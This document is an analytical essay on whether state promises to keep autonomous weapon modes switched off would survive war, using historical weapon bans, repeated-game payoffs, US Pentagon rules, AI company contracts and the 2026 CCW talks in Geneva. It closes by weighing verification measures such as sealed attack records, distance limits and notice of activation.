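How well wartime limits on weapons seem to have held depends heavily on which limits one counts. Scharre and Lamberth's summary lists nine legally binding limits on the use of weapons in war that states adopted between 1868 and 1936. Five of them held, at least mostly or in spirit. These include the bans on exploding bullets, expanding bullets and poison, which put armies at little military disadvantage. The four that failed covered gas shells, bombs dropped from balloons, air attacks on undefended towns and submarine attacks on merchant ships.

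Knowing whether a weapon was used can also distort judgments of its value. Gas looks unimportant now partly because armies didn't use it in the Second World War. If Germany had used it against the Normandy landings, historians might list it among the weapons too useful to give up. A fair test would rate each weapon by what officers wrote about it before the war.

The ban on gas counts as both a success and a failure, because it held between Britain and Germany but failed between Japan and China. A limit on autonomy might likewise hold between two countries with similar drone fleets but fail when one of them fights a weaker neighbour.

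Most of these cases come from the two world wars, when governments were fighting for survival or believed they were. A clash over an island or a border would put less pressure on a limit. Historians are also less likely to write about a small war in which both sides kept their limits, so the best-known cases probably make restraint look rarer than it is. Morrow's study avoids some of this bias by including 48 wars, but it covers only the laws of war. If a government ordered its own forces to leave a drone's autonomous mode off and never announced the order, that kind of study would not include it, whether or not the order held.

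## How credible promises of restraint are

A government may sincerely promise in peacetime to leave its weapons' autonomy off. War can change what it would gain by switching it on, for example if its radio links fail or its ships come under fire. War also often shifts the decision from the diplomats and lawyers who wrote the promise to generals and a frightened cabinet.

A promise is also weak evidence of a state's intentions. In the activation game, a state that plans to switch on autonomy gets 3 if its rival stays off and only 2 if the rival switches too. It therefore wants its rival to stay off, and promising restraint is an easy way to encourage that. A state that means to keep its word would make the same promise, so the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about games of the same kind.

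### When breaking a promise pays

A promise of restraint is harder to keep in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state gets 5 if it alone switches and 4 if both hold back. But if the two states play repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation may deter them from switching.

Suppose both leave autonomy off until one of them switches, and both then keep it on in every later round. Let T be the payoff from switching alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and P the payoff when both switch. Let *d* be the weight a state gives to each round compared with the one before it, so that if *d* is 0.9, a gain next week is worth nine-tenths of the same gain this week. The state compares two totals:

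keeping the promise: R + *d*R + *d*²R + … = R / (1 − *d*)

breaking it: T + *d*P + *d*²P + … = T + *d*P / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when:

*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 4 and P = 2, *d* must be at least 1/3, which most governments would probably meet. But if jamming and the danger of defeat raise T to 9, *d* must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

War can also lower *d*, which reflects both the state's patience and the chance of another round. A state that expects no next round has no retaliation to fear. If *d* is simply the chance of another round, the confrontation lasts 1 / (1 − *d*) rounds on average. The promise then holds with the peacetime payoffs if the state expects at least 1.5 rounds, and with the wartime payoffs if it expects at least 3.5. A state that expects to win or lose an island in three rounds would keep its promise with the peacetime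 payoffs and break it with the wartime ones. If both sides know which round will be the last, restraint can fail from the first round. Both will switch on autonomy in the last round whatever happens, so neither loses anything later by switching it on in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Secrecy also makes the promise harder to keep. If cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheat collects T three times before retaliation begins. The cube of *d* must then be at least 1/3, so *d* must be at least 0.69 even with the peacetime payoffs. With the wartime payoffs, *d* must be at least 0.89, which means the state has to expect about nine rounds.

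Permanent retaliation is also dangerous when a rival can mistake a fibre-optic drone for an autonomous one, because a single false alarm would end a limit that both sides had kept. The rival could instead retaliate for two rounds and then return to restraint. But each round of retaliation lowers a cheating state's payoff from 4 to 2, so two rounds reduce its total payoff by at most 4. That can deter a state that would gain 1 by cheating, as in peacetime, but not one that would gain 5, as in wartime, however patient it is.

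### Exits in American policy

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive is an instruction to American forces, not a promise to other countries. A rival can treat it only as evidence of how those forces are likely to behave.

The rules also allow a waiver for urgent military need. Any of the senior reviewers (three under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) can request one from the deputy secretary of defense. The directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. The rules on testing and the general requirement for appropriate human judgment still apply under a waiver.

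Peacetime approval may matter more than a waiver. Once officials have approved both the semi-autonomous and autonomous modes of a weapon for fielding, commanders don't need another senior review to use the autonomous one, unless the weapon's software, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. The main remaining barriers to activation are the commander's orders and the rules of engagement, which can change overnight.

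The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. By early December, three months after the White House's deadline for an update, it didn't appear to have published one. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the update will change, or whether officials have finished it. Under a law passed in 2023, the defense secretary must notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some lawmakers may learn of a change before the public does.

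Other guidance is even harder for a rival to read. The newest public edition of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018. According to NDTV, the April 2026 edition calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. China can't be reassured by guidelines that are unwritten or that only Americans with access have read.

Congress could make some of the rules more durable. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reported in June. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A president can't repeal a statute alone, so these limits would be stronger than a directive's. But the bill doesn't define appropriate judgment, and a commander could argue that approving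 ten minutes of automatic fire is enough. In June the bill hadn't reached the Senate floor, and the House would also have to agree to these provisions.

Horowitz told NOTUS that such a law was a good way for Congress to protect the human decision to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was more cautious about fixed rules. He expected any policy to be out of date within six months and wanted the debate to include what adversaries were doing. If most lawmakers agree with Rounds, Congress may loosen a limit when it believes a rival has loosened its own.

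The administration also expects to do a good deal without new laws. The two officials setting up the Pentagon's autonomous warfare command wrote on 30 November that they would discuss its powers with Congress by the end of the year, and that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They meant the organisation of the command, not who approves an attack, but a rival would still have reason to doubt that Congress could slow an activation in wartime.

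### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts defence contractors' use of its products, and Anthropic sued. A US appeals court had upheld the designation by 1 October, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

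Anthropic kept to its limit despite considerable harm to itself, which is good evidence that a company's promise can be sincere. It is much weaker evidence that such promises keep autonomy off, because a military can change suppliers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. OpenAI's published terms barred the Pentagon from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing. Without that provision, the Pentagon could have loosened the contract by rewriting its own directive.

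Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons wasn't meant to be permanent either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. The company could therefore drop its objection if models became reliable enough, without breaking a promise.

A supplier can also enforce contract terms only on software it controls. A drone can recognise vehicles with a small program on its own processor, and no company can withdraw a program that already runs offline at the front. A supplier's limits have more effect on large models that help headquarters find and assign targets. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. A government that relies this heavily on a supplier has a strong reason to remove the supplier's veto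 before the next war.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

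Two more ambitious plans followed in October. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair part of the coming conference suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

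The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November and finished before dawn on 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. the draft still committed members to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*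 (2026) describes much the same outcome.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both views are reasonable, but the result does almost nothing to make promises of restraint more credible before 2028, because no state accepted a new limit on its weapons.

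Some of the states that opposed binding rules may have done so because they think others would sign and then cheat, not because they plan to switch on autonomy in war. Whatever their reasons, their refusal means that a treaty made elsewhere by the countries that want one would probably leave out several of the armed forces most able to switch it on.

A binding protocol would have its own limits. A state can leave the convention with one year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The landmine treaty has a similar rule, which gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while still at peace. The convention also has no inspectors to check a drone's software.

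### How monitoring can expose the state it checks

Inspectors would solve only part of the problem. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to catch a cheat but not so much that it endangers a state that complies. If no level of access meets both conditions, states arm even though both would prefer a verified agreement. Their examples include Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services, the kind of exposure Iraq had feared.

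It is hard to let a rival verify the limits on an autonomous weapon without exposing the weapon's weaknesses. An inspector who reads a drone's targeting software could check whether it has a search mode, but might also learn which decoys fool it. A rival with that knowledge could make many of the drones useless within days.

War makes the trade-off worse because a rival needs better access just when revealing anything is most dangerous for the state that made the promise. Suppose that state gives each round nine-tenths of the weight of the one before. With the peacetime payoffs, it would keep its promise even if the rival took ten rounds to catch it cheating, but with the wartime payoffs, the rival would have to catch it within three.

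### Measures that could make restraint believable

The judgments in this table are rough, and most of them assume that states agree on the measure before a crisis.

| Measure | Does it survive jamming? | Does it overcome secrecy? | Does it help in a short war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of attacks | Partly | Mostly, but only afterwards | Very little |
| Limits on targets or places | Mostly | Often for places, less for targets | Yes, if forces start far apart |
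| Defensive exceptions | Yes | Only if the defences look different | Yes |
| Incident channels | Yes | Only with supporting evidence | Between clashes |
| Notice of activation | Yes | For defences more than for attacks | For defences more than for attacks |

#### Sealed records

Altmann and Sauer call their sealed record a "glass box", in contrast to an aircraft's black box. Altmann had worked on the idea with the physicist Mark Gubrud in 2013, and they proposed using cryptographic codes to show that nobody had altered a record. Such a system could work like this:

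1. The weapon and its control station record what the operator saw, which target the operator approved and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code, called a hash. Changing even one second of the video would produce a different code.
3. The state promptly gives the code to an international body but keeps the record secret.
4. If someone suspects a violation, investigators ask for the record of that attack and check it against the code.

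This fits Coe and Vaynman's conditions better than inspecting the software, because the state reveals only the attacks that investigators ask about. Investigators wouldn't need to see many. If a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without human approval, a random check of 50 attacks has about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one that lacked approval. If only 10 lacked it, the chance falls to about 40 percent.

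A matching code shows that nobody has changed the record, but not that a person pressed the button. A state could write a program that sends fake approvals, though 40 approvals in one second would look suspicious. One-way attack drones also destroy their own records, leaving only the control station's copy, which ends when jamming cuts the link. That copy would show that an operator had picked a truck, but not whether the drone then followed that truck or found another.

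Investigators would usually arrive after the fighting, so a violation would resemble a breach in a repeated game that stays hidden until the last round. A state fighting for its survival might not care about a bad report afterward, but a state that expects a border clash every year would have more to lose from a bad report after each clash.

#### Limits on targets and places

States could ban only the most worrying uses of autonomy. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A state gives up less under such a rule than under a complete ban, so it has less to gain by breaking the rule. But a rival often can't tell from a wreck whether software or a person chose the target. The states would also have to decide whether a truck full of soldiers counts as people or equipment.

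Limits on where drones may go are easier to check than limits on their software settings. Two navies might agree to keep drones with an autonomous mode at least 50 km from each other's ships. A ship's radar operator can see that a drone is too close without knowing its settings, although small, low-flying drones could be hard to detect. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs about 17 minutes to cover 50 km, so the defenders would have time to ask for an explanation or prepare to fire. The navies would also reveal very little about their software.

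Jamming could still cause accidental breaches by sending drones off course. A drone whose navigation drifts by 2 percent of the distance it flies will be 2 km off course after 100 km, so a margin of several kilometres should prevent most of these breaches. The rule would do nothing on a front like Ukraine's, where the two sides are within a few kilometres of each other.

#### Defensive exceptions

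A promise to keep human approval for every shot would probably fail in the first missile raid, so a more credible promise would exempt short-range defences. Suppose the exemption makes both sides' ships safer, raising the wartime payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 6. The payoff when both switch stays at 2, since both would be using automatic defences anyway. With T still at 9, *d* has to be at least 3/7, or about 0.43, instead of 0.71. T might even fall, because a rival with automatic defences would be a harder target.

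The exception has to be narrower than the Pentagon's, which includes weapons that protect uncrewed vessels. States could limit it to guns and interceptors with a range of, say, 5 km that defend a crewed ship or a fixed base. Rivals can observe those features from outside, but not whether a drone's owner intends to use it defensively.

#### Incident channels

A telephone line between defence ministries doesn't depend on the radio links that drones use, so battlefield jamming shouldn't affect it. But it works only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

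Even if the other side answers the call, it may doubt that the attack was an accident. The caller could support its claim by releasing the sealed record of that one attack and visibly pulling its drones back 20 km. This would take hours, so it could prevent a second clash but not the first.

#### Notice of activation

At Helsinki in 1975, European countries, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce large military exercises 21 days in advance. A state could similarly promise 24 hours' notice before it switches on weapon autonomy. If it kept this promise, a rival that already had an autonomous mode could switch it on at the same time, and most of the advantage of switching first would disappear.

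For the same reason, a state planning a surprise attack would say nothing. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines allowed for a similar problem by requiring countries at war to announce the areas they had made dangerous only "as soon as military exigencies permit". A promise of notice with that condition would be almost worthless in a short war.

A warning that defensive weapons have been switched to automatic is more believable than a promise of restraint. A navy that has put its guns on automatic wants other countries' aircraft to stay away, so it has a selfish reason to announce it and state a safe distance. It could do so without revealing how its software works, and the warning would help airlines as much as the enemy.

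### What a breakable rule can still do

A state in a desperate war may break any of these rules, but the rule can still affect when the state switches on autonomy and how well the autonomous mode works. A rule that stops engineers from writing a search mode could delay activation by months, whereas an order not to use a finished mode gives much less protection.

Even a rule that lasted only through the first month of a war would be useful, because the software is least reliable then and leaders may still be working out whether the first shots were an accident.

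A rule can also make activation more politically damaging. An official who has to sign a waiver knows that a parliamentary inquiry or an ally may later ask why. Suppose this lowers the government's payoff from switching by 2. The wartime gain from switching alone then falls from 9 to 7, and *d* has to be at least 0.6 instead of 0.71. The promise would hold if the government expected the confrontation to last at least 2.5 rounds, instead of 3.5. But this works only if the government thinks people will find out, and a government that expects to fall within a week may not worry about an inquiry.

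A rule could do harm if a rival trusted it so much that it left its aircraft parked in rows. The rival can keep its own promise and still prepare for a breach. It might disperse its aircraft, store spare drones and practise switching on autonomy quickly, though such practice could look like preparation to switch first. These precautions would reduce both the harm a breach could do to the rival and the other side's incentive to commit one. If they cut what a cheat gains in war from 9 to 6, *d* needs to be only 0.5.
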